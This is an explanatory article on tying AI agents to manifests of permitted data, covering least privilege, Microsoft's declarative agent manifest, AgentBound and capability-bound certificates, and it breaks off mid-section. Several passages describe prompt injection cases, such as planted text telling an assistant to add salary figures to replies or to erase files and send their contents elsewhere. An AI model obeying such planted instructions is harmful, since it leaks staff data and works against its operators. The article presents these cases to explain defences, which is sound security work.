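# Binding AI agents to a manifest of the data they may read, and checking the binding before deployment

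## What does it mean to bind an AI agent to the data it may read?

Binding an AI agent to the data it may read is a form of access control, the part of computer security that governs who can use which information. An organisation gives the agent its own identity, writes a machine-readable list of the stored data it may read, and links the list to the identity so that later changes to either can be detected. Before the agent goes live, a registry compares the list with the access the agent actually has, and blocks deployment if they differ. Most of the ideas behind this date from the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers developed them for programs whose behaviour, unlike an AI agent's, someone had written down in advance.

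### Agents and retrieval

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools and data, which chooses its own steps towards a goal. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text, but tools let it act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user sets a task in ordinary words and the model calls tools in a loop to complete it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails and save a summary of what happened as a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages and writes the file. The model worked out this sequence after reading the request, without a programmer specifying it.

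Definitions of an AI agent vary a little. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, stress planning and acting in open-ended environments, while South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, stresses acting on decisions the model makes as it runs. Both definitions exclude chatbots that only reply. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) counts credentials among an agent's parts, alongside the model, the tools and the objective. Credentials matter most for access to data. They are the keys, passwords or tokens that a program presents to other systems, and they determine what the agent can open, regardless of its instructions.

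Retrieval is the step in which an agent searches stored data and adds what it finds to the model's input. A model's training will not normally have included a particular firm's leave policy, so when an employee asks about parental leave, the agent searches the firm's documents and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. The model writes its answer from both. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that this can happen many times within one request. The data may sit on a separate server, which the agent reaches through a common protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). South explains that in MCP, files and similar read-only sources are called "resources", and functions that let the model act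 are called "tools".

Anything an agent can search may turn up in an answer to anyone who can talk to it. For example, a hypothetical firm has a benefits assistant that answers employees' questions about pensions, insurance and leave. The firm keeps its documents in five segments: benefits policies (1,200 documents), the staff handbook (300), payroll (40,000), medical leave (2,500) and board papers (600). The assistant needs only the policies and the handbook, 1,500 documents in total, but somebody in a hurry gives it access to all five segments.

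### Who is asking, and what they may have

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that requester may have. Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with "principal", the entity to which a system grants access and therefore the unit of accountability. Authorisation depends on authentication, since a system cannot apply a rule about the benefits assistant until it can tell that the benefits assistant is calling. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

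An agent often involves two identities, its own and that of the person it acts for, but many organisations establish only one. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes the most common shortcut, which is to run the agent inside the session of whoever launched it. The agent then inherits all of that person's permissions, however narrow its task, and nobody can tell the two apart in the logs. If the benefits assistant runs under the personnel director's login, it can open all five segments because the director can, and a stray search of the payroll files is logged as the director's. A shared service account separates the agent from the user, but such accounts typically have no owner and no expiry date. In both cases there is nothing to attach a narrower list to, so the agent first needs its own identity, meaning an identifier that belongs to it alone and credentials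 to prove it.

### One table of permissions, read two ways

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pictured permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for something that seeks access (a user, a program), each column for something that needs protection, and each cell holds the kinds of access allowed. For the invented firm, with the assistant's access as it ought to be, part of the table might look like this:

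| | Benefits policies | Staff handbook | Payroll | Medical leave | Board papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits assistant | read | read | none | none | none |
| Payroll agent | none | read | read | none | none |
| Personnel director | read | read | read | read | read |

An access control list is one column of this table, stored with the data. The payroll segment's list has two entries, the payroll agent and the director, and the software guarding payroll looks up each caller there. A system can instead split the table into rows and let each requester carry its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a permission a capability, "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. A modern capability token provides this proof with cryptography. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian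 and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a token that is a signed record of the agent, the issuer, the resource and the limits on use, including an expiry date. The service that receives the token can verify all of this before acting.

Both views contain the same information as long as the table doesn't change. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro rejected the common inference that the two kinds of system are therefore equivalent, because permissions change and the systems differ in who can change them. The power to edit an access control list usually goes with the resource, while each holder of capabilities manages its own. Lists also need up-to-date names for every possible caller, which are hard to maintain when callers appear and vanish, so in practice such systems group many programs under one user account. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer tokens for a similar reason,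 because they expect agents to be numerous and short-lived.

Whether access is organized by row or by column also matters for binding. A list of everything one agent may read is a row. If the firm enforces access by column, as many do, the assistant's actual access is spread over five lists, and somebody has to collect the entries before anyone can compare them with the row. Lampson gave the need to list what a given program can access as one reason to store permissions by row.

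### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is confusing because people who work on agents use it in three senses. AI researchers usually mean what a model can do, as when Chan and colleagues write that some infrastructure becomes useful only after agents acquire certain capabilities, such as negotiating complex agreements. Security engineers often mean the token just described. In a manifest, a capability is an entry in a declaration. For example, Kalyanasundaram describes "Agent Cards", files in which agents advertise their identity, their capabilities and the authentication they require.

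What an agent's model can do, what its manifest lists and what the agent can access may all differ. The benefits assistant's model may be able to summarise a salary table, while its manifest omits payroll. If the assistant holds a token that opens payroll, the omission protects nothing, because a manifest entry neither grants nor blocks access to a file.

A capability manifest is a machine-readable list of what an agent's owner declares the agent may use. The relevant entries here are knowledge scopes, which are named segments of data such as a site, a folder, a table or a search index.

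### Least privilege and the four sets

To decide what goes on the list, one can apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued for this mainly because it limits the damage a program can do when it fails and leaves fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse.

They paired this with the rule that a system should deny access by default and grant it only by explicit permission. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out somebody who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may never come to light in ordinary use. A manifest should follow the same rule, so that an agent can't read any segment the manifest omits.

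To apply least privilege to an agent one has to compare several sets of segments, which are easy to run together:

- N, needed: the segments that the agent's function requires.
- D, declared: the segments that its manifest lists.
- C, ceiling: the widest set that policy allows for an agent of this kind.
- G, granted: the segments that its credentials can in fact open.

In the ideal case N = D = G, and all three lie within C. For the benefits assistant, N contains two segments and 1,500 documents, while G contains five segments and 44,600 documents. The excess, G minus N, is 43,100 documents, or 96.6% of everything the assistant can read. An agent with any excess is over-provisioned. The percentage is a crude measure of danger, because payroll accounts for 40,000 of the excess documents and board papers for only 600, yet the firm might well consider exposure of the board papers worse.

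Software can compare D, C and G because all three are recorded, but N is a judgement about what the job involves, and a person has to make it. Suppose the assistant's owner lists all five segments in the manifest to avoid delays. D then equals G, so software comparing them finds nothing wrong, even though the excess is still 96.6%.

The ceiling is meant to catch this. If policy bars agents that answer staff questions from reading payroll and board papers, the five-segment manifest fails. But if the same policy lets them read medical leave documents, a three-segment manifest passes, and the assistant can read 4,000 documents, 2,500 (62.5%) of which it doesn't need. So a ceiling limits how wrong the owner can be about N, but doesn't guarantee that the owner is right.

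If G leaves out part of N, the error tends to be corrected, because the assistant cannot answer questions about the handbook and employees notice within days. But nobody complains about an agent that can read too much. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 describes how excess access builds up. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick. As the work expands, the team adds even broader access, and nobody goes back to redesign the role.

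### From declaration to enforcement

The binding takes effect through a chain of five steps.

1. Declare. The owner writes a manifest for the benefits assistant that lists two knowledge scopes, benefits policies and the staff handbook.
2. Bind. The owner or a signing service ties the manifest to the assistant's identity, for instance with a digital signature that covers both. Nobody can then substitute a longer list, or attach this one to another agent, without the change showing.
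3. Register. The firm enters the assistant, its owner, its manifest and its status in an identity registry, the authoritative record that other systems consult before they trust an agent.
4. Check. Before the assistant goes live, the registry compares D with C and with G. It finds that the credentials open payroll, which the manifest omits, and it stops the deployment until somebody withdraws the access or justifies a new manifest.
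5. Enforce. Once the assistant is running, the systems that hold the data test each request it makes.

"Binding" is also used in a related sense. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as the link between an agent and a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation. That link gives outsiders someone to hold responsible, whereas the binding in step 2 fixes which list belongs to which agent. An organisation will normally want both kinds of binding.

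Enforcement is still needed alongside the check. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system must test every access to every object, a principle known as complete mediation, and Microsoft advises that each downstream service re-check an agent's role and scope on every call. But enforcement applies whatever permissions exist, including mistaken ones. If the payroll list includes the benefits assistant by mistake, the payroll system will check each of the assistant's requests against the list and approve it. Exposing the mistake requires comparing the list with a separate statement of the access the assistant should have, which the manifest provides.

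### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Programs had too much access long before agents existed, but this often did little harm because a conventional program reads only what its code tells it to read. An agent has no such fixed path. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that users state a goal and the agent selects the operations while it gathers information. The agent may therefore read quite different data depending on how it pursues the same goal. For example, when an employee asks a benefits assistant how much sick pay remains this year, the assistant might search payroll and medical leave records to give a fuller answer, because it has access to them. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction.

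This also makes N harder to write down. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no equivalent code to inspect. An agent told to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, needs to open that issue and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. The least privilege for each task is known only once the user states the task.

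The other difficulty is that text can steer an agent. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one body of text, and it may act on an instruction that it finds in a document. This is called prompt injection when an attacker has planted the instruction. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads as data but any outsider can write to. They treat the result as a case of the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, an outsider who cannot open payroll might get a sentence into a handbook page telling the assistant to add salary figures to its replies. Whether the assistant complies depends partly on the model, but G determines whether it has any salary figures to add.

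Training a model to ignore instructions in documents helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues see two obstacles. First, agents legitimately take instructions from what they read, such as a tool's documentation, so refusing all such instructions would severely limit what they can do. Second, training can't guarantee that a model behaves well every time. If it correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Zhou and Zhang would let retrieved text inform an agent's decisions, but not authorise anything merely by entering the model's input. A data store can enforce this by refusing the assistant's request for payroll, whatever the model has read. This protection is limited, because an injected instruction can still make the assistant misuse the 1,500 documents it properly needs, but it keeps the other 43,100 out of reach.

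It is not settled how narrow the limit should be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's access to cover the minimum for its current task and to adjust as the task evolves. A list fixed at deployment cannot adjust in this way. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's current term for AI), still gives the status as soliciting comments.

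## What does a manifest say, and how are knowledge scopes written down?

A list of what an agent may read needs a format that people can review and software can check. Microsoft publishes one for declarative agents. Customers build these agents on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, by writing a configuration file instead of a program. This file, called the manifest, is written in JSON, a common notation that represents data as named fields and their values. The latest version of the format, according to Microsoft's documentation, is 1.7, released in May 2026.

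### The fields of the manifest

The Microsoft reference for version 1.7 describes fourteen top-level fields, four of them compulsory: the version number, a name, a description and the instructions. The instructions are up to 8,000 characters of ordinary prose about how the agent should behave. Of the ten optional fields, some shape the conversation, such as sample questions, a disclaimer and prepared answers, and four bear on what the agent can read:

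- `capabilities` lists the knowledge sources the agent may search, along with functions such as drawing images and running Python code. Knowledge scopes go here.
- `actions` lists up to ten plugins that call outside services. A plugin connected to a payroll service could bring salaries into the model's input even if no knowledge scope mentioned payroll.
- `worker_agents`, still in preview, lists other declarative agents that this one can use. Each has its own manifest, so a reviewer has to open those as well to learn what might reach the user.
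- `user_overrides` lists capabilities that a user can switch off. Users can narrow the agent this way but cannot widen it.

A manifest has no field for an owner, an approver or an expiry date, so an organisation has to record these elsewhere. The optional `id` field identifies the manifest, not the account the agent runs under, so the organisation needs some other means, such as a digital signature, to tie the manifest to one agent.

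Limiting an agent's capabilities restricts its use of data more reliably than instructions do. If the benefits assistant's owner writes "never use payroll files" in the instructions, the model will probably comply, but a sentence planted in a document might lead it to use them anyway. If the owner leaves payroll out of the knowledge scopes, the assistant's searches don't cover payroll.

Microsoft treats a manifest as invalid if it contains any field the format does not define. This improves security, because software that ignored unknown fields would treat a folder list with a misspelt field name as missing, and a missing list gives the agent access to everything.

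### Scopes for each kind of source

Authors can narrow most knowledge sources by listing specific items. SharePoint holds an organisation's shared document sites, and OneDrive holds each person's files. Connectors bring in data from outside systems, such as the project tracker Jira. Dataverse is Microsoft's business database. The table combines the 1.7 reference with Microsoft's *Add knowledge sources to your declarative agent*, which gives the rule for email.

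| Source | What an author can list | Longest list | Reach with no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and OneDrive | sites, libraries, folders, files | no stated limit | all such sources in the organisation |
| Connectors | connections, and items or containers inside them | no stated limit | all connectors in the organisation |
| Dataverse | tables | no stated limit | no stated rule |
| Email | mailboxes and folders | 25 group mailboxes | all the user's email |
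| Teams messages | channels and chats | 5 | all channels, meetings and chats |
| Meetings | single meetings or series | 5 | all meetings |
| Web search | websites | 4 | the whole web |

Some entries cover more or less than they appear to. In Agent Builder, Microsoft's form-based tool for making these agents, a SharePoint address includes everything beneath it, so an address one level too high can include every site below it. A meeting series covers only its last four meetings.

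The tool used to write a manifest also limits how narrowly an agent's knowledge can be scoped. Someone who edits the manifest directly can restrict an agent to one mailbox folder or one meeting. Agent Builder only lets them add all of their email, or all their meetings together with their chats.

### The benefits assistant's manifest, written twice

Suppose the invented firm keeps each of its five document segments in a separate SharePoint site. The benefits assistant needs two of these sites, and a manifest that lists them takes fifteen lines. The words in capitals stand in for the long identifiers that SharePoint assigns to sites.

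```json
{
  "version": "v1.7",
  "name": "Benefits assistant",
  "description": "Answers staff questions about pensions, insurance and leave.",
  "instructions": "Answer from the benefits policies and the staff handbook.",
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "name": "OneDriveAndSharePoint",
      "items_by_sharepoint_ids": [
        { "site_id": "ID-OF-BENEFITS-POLICIES-SITE" },
        { "site_id": "ID-OF-STAFF-HANDBOOK-SITE" }
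      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Here is the same manifest without the list:

```json
{
  "version": "v1.7",
  "name": "Benefits assistant",
  "description": "Answers staff questions about pensions, insurance and leave.",
  "instructions": "Answer from the benefits policies and the staff handbook.",
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "name": "OneDriveAndSharePoint"
    }
  ]
}
```

Both are valid. The shorter one's instructions still mention only policies and the handbook, but under Microsoft's rule this agent "can access all OneDrive and SharePoint sources in the organization". Its declared scope now includes payroll, medical leave and board papers, along with every employee's OneDrive.

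The longer version can name the wrong site. The machine-readable rules in Microsoft's *Declarative agent manifest object* accept almost any text as a site identifier, so software that checks only a manifest's form will accept either the payroll site's identifier or the handbook's. A human reviewer may also miss the error, since real identifiers are strings of random-looking characters. The manifest's author can list web addresses instead, which are easier to read.

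### The user's own permissions

Even when an agent's scope is "all sources in the organisation", Copilot searches on behalf of the user who is asking, and Microsoft states that it retrieves only content that user already has permission to open. The same applies to outside data brought in by a connector.

If D is the set of segments the manifest declares and P(u) the set that user u may open, the agent can read the overlap of the two on that user's behalf:

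R(u) = D ∩ P(u)

Leaving out the list makes D everything, so R(u) becomes P(u), and the user's permissions are the only limit left. For the invented firm's five segments, the number of documents within reach would be:

| Person asking | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who may open policies and handbook | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The same employee, after someone shares payroll with all staff by mistake | 1,500 | 41,500 |
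| Personnel director, who may open all five | 1,500 | 44,600 |

The missing list therefore matters to an ordinary employee only when the firm's permissions are untidy. This is common enough that Microsoft sells tools for it. In November 2026 Microsoft described an assistant for SharePoint administrators that finds "overshared" sites, meaning sites open to more people than they should be. Microsoft's *Configure SharePoint Site Access and Sharing Controls for Agents* also warns that loose access to a site leads directly to overly broad answers from individual agents.

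The director's case is different because the director is already allowed to read all 44,600 documents. The danger there is prompt injection into an agent that has the director's access. Microsoft advises organisations to enable only declarative agents with trusted knowledge sources, and to keep sensitive operations away from any agent that must use untrusted ones.

This arrangement also makes it harder to compare declared access with granted access. When an agent borrows its user's permissions, the granted set G changes with each person who opens the chat. An agent with its own credentials has one fixed G, but the user's permissions don't limit what it reads unless someone builds that check separately.

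Embedded files are an exception to the rule about user permissions. In Agent Builder, an author can upload up to 20 files into the agent, and anyone who can use the agent can get answers from them. Microsoft's information barriers, which stop chosen groups of staff from sharing information, don't apply to these files. A sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that carries access rules, still blocks users who lack the right to extract the labelled content. But if the benefits assistant's owner uploads an unlabelled payroll spreadsheet, the whole staff can ask about it. The manifest format has a field for embedded files, but Microsoft has not yet enabled it.

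### Open and closed defaults

A default is open if leaving a setting out of the manifest grants access, and closed if leaving it out denies access. Microsoft's format uses both. If the author leaves out the SharePoint capability, the agent doesn't search SharePoint, which is a closed default. If the author includes the capability but leaves out its list, the agent can search all of SharePoint, which is an open default. The capability for looking up colleagues has a closed default at both levels. Even when the author includes it, the agent sees only basic details such as names and job titles unless the author also asks for related emails and documents.

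For a general assistant that acts as its user, the open default may well be right, with the user's permissions as the limit. Many people want an assistant that can search everything they can, and a list would only get in the way. Microsoft also presents scoping largely as a way to get better answers, since an agent that searches five relevant chats will find less clutter than one that searches five hundred.

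The benefits assistant has a narrower job, and for agents like it, the open default means a small mistake can give the agent access to far more data than it needs. The caps on list length make this worse. If a project agent needs six Teams channels but the list holds only five, the author must either drop a channel the agent needs or delete the list, which opens every channel, meeting and chat the user can see. With a closed default, deleting the list would leave the agent with no channels.

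Empty lists are a smaller problem. Microsoft's machine-readable rules require at least one entry in a list of SharePoint items, connectors or websites, so an author who deletes the last entry gets an error message. The lists for Teams messages and meetings have no such minimum. The reference covers what happens if the list is absent, but not if it is present and empty, and Microsoft's sample for Teams shows an empty one. A completely blank entry also satisfies the SharePoint rule, because every identifier inside an entry is optional.

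An organisation can impose a closed default on top of this format by refusing any manifest that includes a knowledge source without at least one properly identified item. Somebody would then have to request and justify an explicit exemption for general-purpose assistants.

### AgentBound, a design with a closed default

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) write manifests for MCP servers, the programs through which an agent reaches files, databases and websites. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges, so a server that looks up maps could also read private keys. Under AgentBound, a server starts with no privileges and gains only those that its manifest declares and the user approves.

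The manifest describes the server, which is an ordinary program, so Christodorescu and colleagues' objection that an agent has no code to inspect largely does not apply here.

Each manifest contains a short description in English and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each to the permissions an Android app would need to do the same work. They dropped phone-only permissions, such as access to body sensors, and merged near-duplicates, such as precise and approximate location. They then added permissions that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables, which are settings (often including secret keys) that an operating system passes to a program. The final list covers files, the operating system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few extras such as the clipboard.

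The entries are generic. For example, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` means reading files but doesn't specify which ones, so someone has to fill in the specifics when the agent first runs. In the paper's example, an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages. The user approves reading from the project's directory, writing to its README file, and fetching from one website. Suppose an attacker has planted text instructing the model to blank every file it reads and send the contents to another site. The model may try to comply, but the file server has no permission to overwrite the code, and the web server cannot contact the attacker's address. AgentBound also blocks any kind of access that a server's manifest doesn't list.

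Leaving the details until the first run is a drawback for a check before deployment. A benefits assistant that reads files would need the same generic entry whether it read the handbook or payroll, so a registry could not distinguish the two cases from the entry. AgentBound does let developers write fixed permissions into the manifest in advance, such as the one web address a server always uses. A registry would need similar detail about folders.

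The researchers also tested whether software could write the manifests. They selected the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and were able to download 296. For each server, one language model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a stronger model merged the drafts into one. They did this once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the manifests in their vocabulary, reading environment variables in 79.6% and reading files in 74.1%.

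They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review, but only 25 replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest as it stood, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it when the researchers reported their results. The headline result, that 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes, matches 17 of the 21 settled cases. This evidence is thin, because a 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 21 runs from about 60% to 92%, and the developers who answered may not resemble the 71 who didn't.

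The generated manifests did less well in a second test, in which two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared the two versions. The versions agreed on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a capability (96.4%), but they agreed completely for only 28 of the 48 servers (58%). In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the software had left out a capability that the human included. With a closed default, somebody is likely to notice such an omission. The developers who objected complained instead that the manifests allowed too much access. One pointed out that the server never accessed local files, though its manifest would let it read them.

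Enforcement takes little time. Running a server inside AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine, plus up to about 400 milliseconds when the server started. A model usually takes far longer than that to produce a reply.

In security tests, AgentBound blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because the manifest permitted only the genuine one. It did not block a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. A second server made the payments and was permitted to do so, so neither server exceeded its permissions. AgentBound also let through an attack that slipped commands into a database query, because the server legitimately needed the database. Bühler and colleagues accept this as a limit of access control in general. A single tester approved the permissions,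 so the results don't show what busy users would approve when prompted.

### How fine should a scope be?

In both formats, the author decides how narrow an entry should be. An author can list a whole site in one line, and new documents in the site then come into scope automatically. Nobody has to update the manifest when the personnel department publishes a new leave policy, but a salary spreadsheet saved to the same site also comes into scope. Someone therefore has to monitor what people store on the site and who can open it. In its guidance on site access, Microsoft expects SharePoint administrators, site owners and security teams to coordinate on this.

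Listing folders works in much the same way, but is less likely to include documents that don't belong. If the manifest listed single documents, the benefits assistant's two lines would become 1,500, one for each document it needs, and each new policy would require another edit. Agent Builder couldn't accept that list, because it allows at most 100 SharePoint files per agent. Listing documents makes sense for an agent that answers from a few stable files, such as a travel policy and its price list.

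A coarse manifest can also work at document level by relying on each document's own permissions. This is harder when an agent searches a separate index, because the permissions have to be copied there with the text. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer that wanted briefings for several groups of staff, drawn from highly sensitive SharePoint files. The engineers copied each document's permissions into the search index as they loaded the documents, so the system could filter results for each reader. Amazon's cloud service copies permissions from SharePoint too, each time it crawls the site, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. A copy can therefore be out of date until the next crawl. AWS also warns that this filtering is "not a security boundary", because the customer's own application still has to establish who the user is.

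When an employee asks how many days of leave they have left, the answer may be one row in a table that covers the entire staff. Microsoft's manifest can limit an agent to certain Dataverse tables but has no field for limiting it to certain rows. For connectors, the manifest's author can add a search filter, for example to admit only items from one region. But all users share the same manifest, so the database's permissions have to limit each employee to their own record.

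A sensitivity label belongs to a document wherever someone files it. The manifest's `sensitivity_label` field is for labelling embedded files, and an author cannot use it to exclude everything marked "Confidential". Systems that store or search the data can exclude documents by label themselves, but this depends on a person or software labelling every document correctly. If the invented firm mislabelled 1% of its 44,600 documents, 446 of them could be wrongly included or excluded.

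An organisation can combine these levels. Microsoft's search service for developers, for example, offers site limits, document permissions and sensitivity labels together. It usually makes sense to write the manifest at the finest level where somebody already maintains the boundary. If medical forms have ended up in the handbook site, moving them out will take less work over the years than listing 300 handbook documents individually.

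Writing the manifest in the same units as the access rights also makes the two easier to compare. The engineers in Microsoft's briefing project used a permission called Sites.Selected, which opens only the SharePoint sites that an administrator chooses. Software can check that list of sites line by line against a manifest that also lists sites. If the manifest lists folders while the credentials open whole sites, every comparison will show excess access, and reviewers will soon learn to ignore the warning.

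All these scopes need continued attention, and the number of agents is large. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its platform for overseeing them, since May. Reviewing each one for a minute a year would take about 833,000 hours. Research so far offers little help with this. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, of which 11 presented attacks, 12 presented defences and only two dealt with operations. They found the literature weak on controls at deployment and on taking capabilities away from agents.

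## How is a manifest tied to one agent's identity?

A manifest is only a text file, so an organisation has to protect it from later edits and from reuse by another agent. The organisation can seal the manifest cryptographically, so that any change can be detected, or record the agent's permissions in a central directory that only certain people can edit.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The method relies on it being hard to find two different files with the same hash.

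A digital signature shows who approved the file, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *InterSAGE* that X.509, the usual certificate format, ties a key to a name. An agent's certificate needs to carry more than a name, such as limits on what the agent may do, and according to the paper, X.509 accommodates them only awkwardly.

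Certificates are public, so an impostor can copy one. The party checking a certificate sends the agent a fresh random number to sign, and only the holder of the private key can sign it. In InterSAGE the number expires after 60 seconds, so an impostor can't reuse an old reply later.

### Putting the manifest in the certificate

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that an ordinary certificate can stay valid after an agent gains new tools. Suppose a firm certifies an agent with two tools, one that writes code and one that tests it, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name and key haven't changed, so its certificate is still valid. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation. The same problem would arise if the benefits assistant gained access to the payroll site.

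Zhou's solution is a capability-bound certificate, which the issuer makes in four steps.

1. The issuer lists the agent's tools, giving each one's identifier, version, code hash and permissions.
2. Software puts the list into canonical form, meaning one agreed order and layout. Without this step, two manifests with the same entries in a different order would have different hashes. Zhou's prototype sorts the entries and encodes them in CBOR, a compact binary format.
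3. Software computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. The issuer signs a certificate containing this hash, along with the agent's identifier and public key, the model it runs on, limits on its use, and start and expiry dates.

For an agent with n tools, the hash in the certificate is:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(s₁, v₁, h₁, P₁), …, (sₙ, vₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)}))

Here s is a tool's identifier, v its version, h the hash of its code and P its permissions. While the agent runs, software computes the same hash from the tools it has at time t. The rule is that the agent gets access only if

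H(t) = H_cert

The benefits assistant's two sites would most naturally go into P, as permissions of its search tool. If somebody adds payroll, P changes, the hashes no longer match, and the assistant loses access until the issuer signs a new certificate. Removing a site has the same effect, because the hash shows only that the list changed, not whether it grew or shrank.

The hash doesn't cover conversations or stored memories. Zhou argues that these should be kept separate from the tools, even though a language model receives both as text. The tools determine what the agent can do and seldom change, while the conversation influences what it chooses to do and changes constantly. If the hash covered both, every message from an employee would invalidate the certificate.

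### Checking a certificate

When the assistant asks for the credential that opens a data store, the verifier goes through four phases and refuses the request if any of them fails.

1. Chain integrity. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from a trusted root down to the agent. It checks every signature, and checks that no certificate has wider limits than the one above it.
2. Capability binding. It hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
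3. Trust constraints. It checks that the certificate allows access to credentials as sensitive as the one requested.
4. Revocation. It checks that the issuer has not withdrawn the certificate.

The first phase matters when agents create other agents. A chain might run from the firm to the personnel department, then to the benefits assistant, then to a helper that the assistant creates. The helper's limits can't exceed the assistant's, but these limits cover only the sensitivity of credentials, the depth of further delegation, the permitted models and the rate of use. Zhou's rule doesn't require the helper's tools or sites to be a subset of the assistant's, so an organisation that wanted this would have to add that requirement.

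On an Apple M2 computer, verifying a certificate in the basic version takes 97 microseconds, about the time needed to check three signatures. Hashing a manifest of 100 tools takes another 52 microseconds. Zhou also ran the whole system, including a tamper-evident log, on a team of five agents that used a commercial language model. The system added about 10 milliseconds to runs lasting about a minute.

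The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an unlisted tool and a tool with altered code. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3% at 95% confidence. The design was meant to catch these attacks, so the tests show that the software works as specified but are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker looking for a way around it.

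An attacker could get around the comparison by falsifying the list that the verifier hashes. In a more private version of the scheme, the agent recomputes the hash itself. An attacker who controls the agent's software could keep submitting the approved list after the real one has changed. The comparison is more reliable if separate software, such as a gateway that handles all the agent's tool calls, measures what the agent is running.

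Closed-source tools are harder to bind. Zhou hashes the code of open-source tools, but for a closed-source tool the issuer can hash only its public description (the name, the version and the format of its requests and replies). The provider can therefore change the code without changing the hash. Zhou suggests rerunning some of the agent's past work to detect such changes, but this works only when they affect the output.

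Re-signing takes very little computing time. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year at under 100 microseconds each, or about a twentieth of a second in total. But Zhou's framework requires a person or organisation to reauthorise every change. If each approval took five minutes, 520 approvals would take about 43 hours a year for a single agent. Zhou proposes approving a range of versions at once, or renewing short-lived certificates automatically. Both save time by accepting some new code without a fresh review.

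### Showing part of a certificate

In the basic version, the verifier needs the whole manifest to recompute the hash. This works inside one firm, but the firm may not want outsiders to see its full list of tools. Zhou's enhanced version uses BBS+ signatures, which let an agent reveal some entries of a signed certificate and keep the rest hidden. The agent can also prove certain facts about a hidden entry, for example that its model is on an approved list, without revealing the model. If the benefits assistant contacted an outside insurer, it could prove it has a valid certificate for its insurance tool without showing the insurer which internal sites it reads.

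With this selective disclosure, the agent needs 14.7 milliseconds to produce a proof and the verifier needs 13.8 milliseconds to check it, about 142 times as long as the basic check. Zhou puts a typical tool call at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the two steps would add between 6% and 57%. Selective disclosure wouldn't help a firm's own registry, which needs the entire list to check whether an agent declares too much.

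### Credentials that name one agent

InterSAGE splits the manifest into separate credentials. Each agent first gets an identity card, which a central registry signs:

identity card = Sign_registry(agent identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max)

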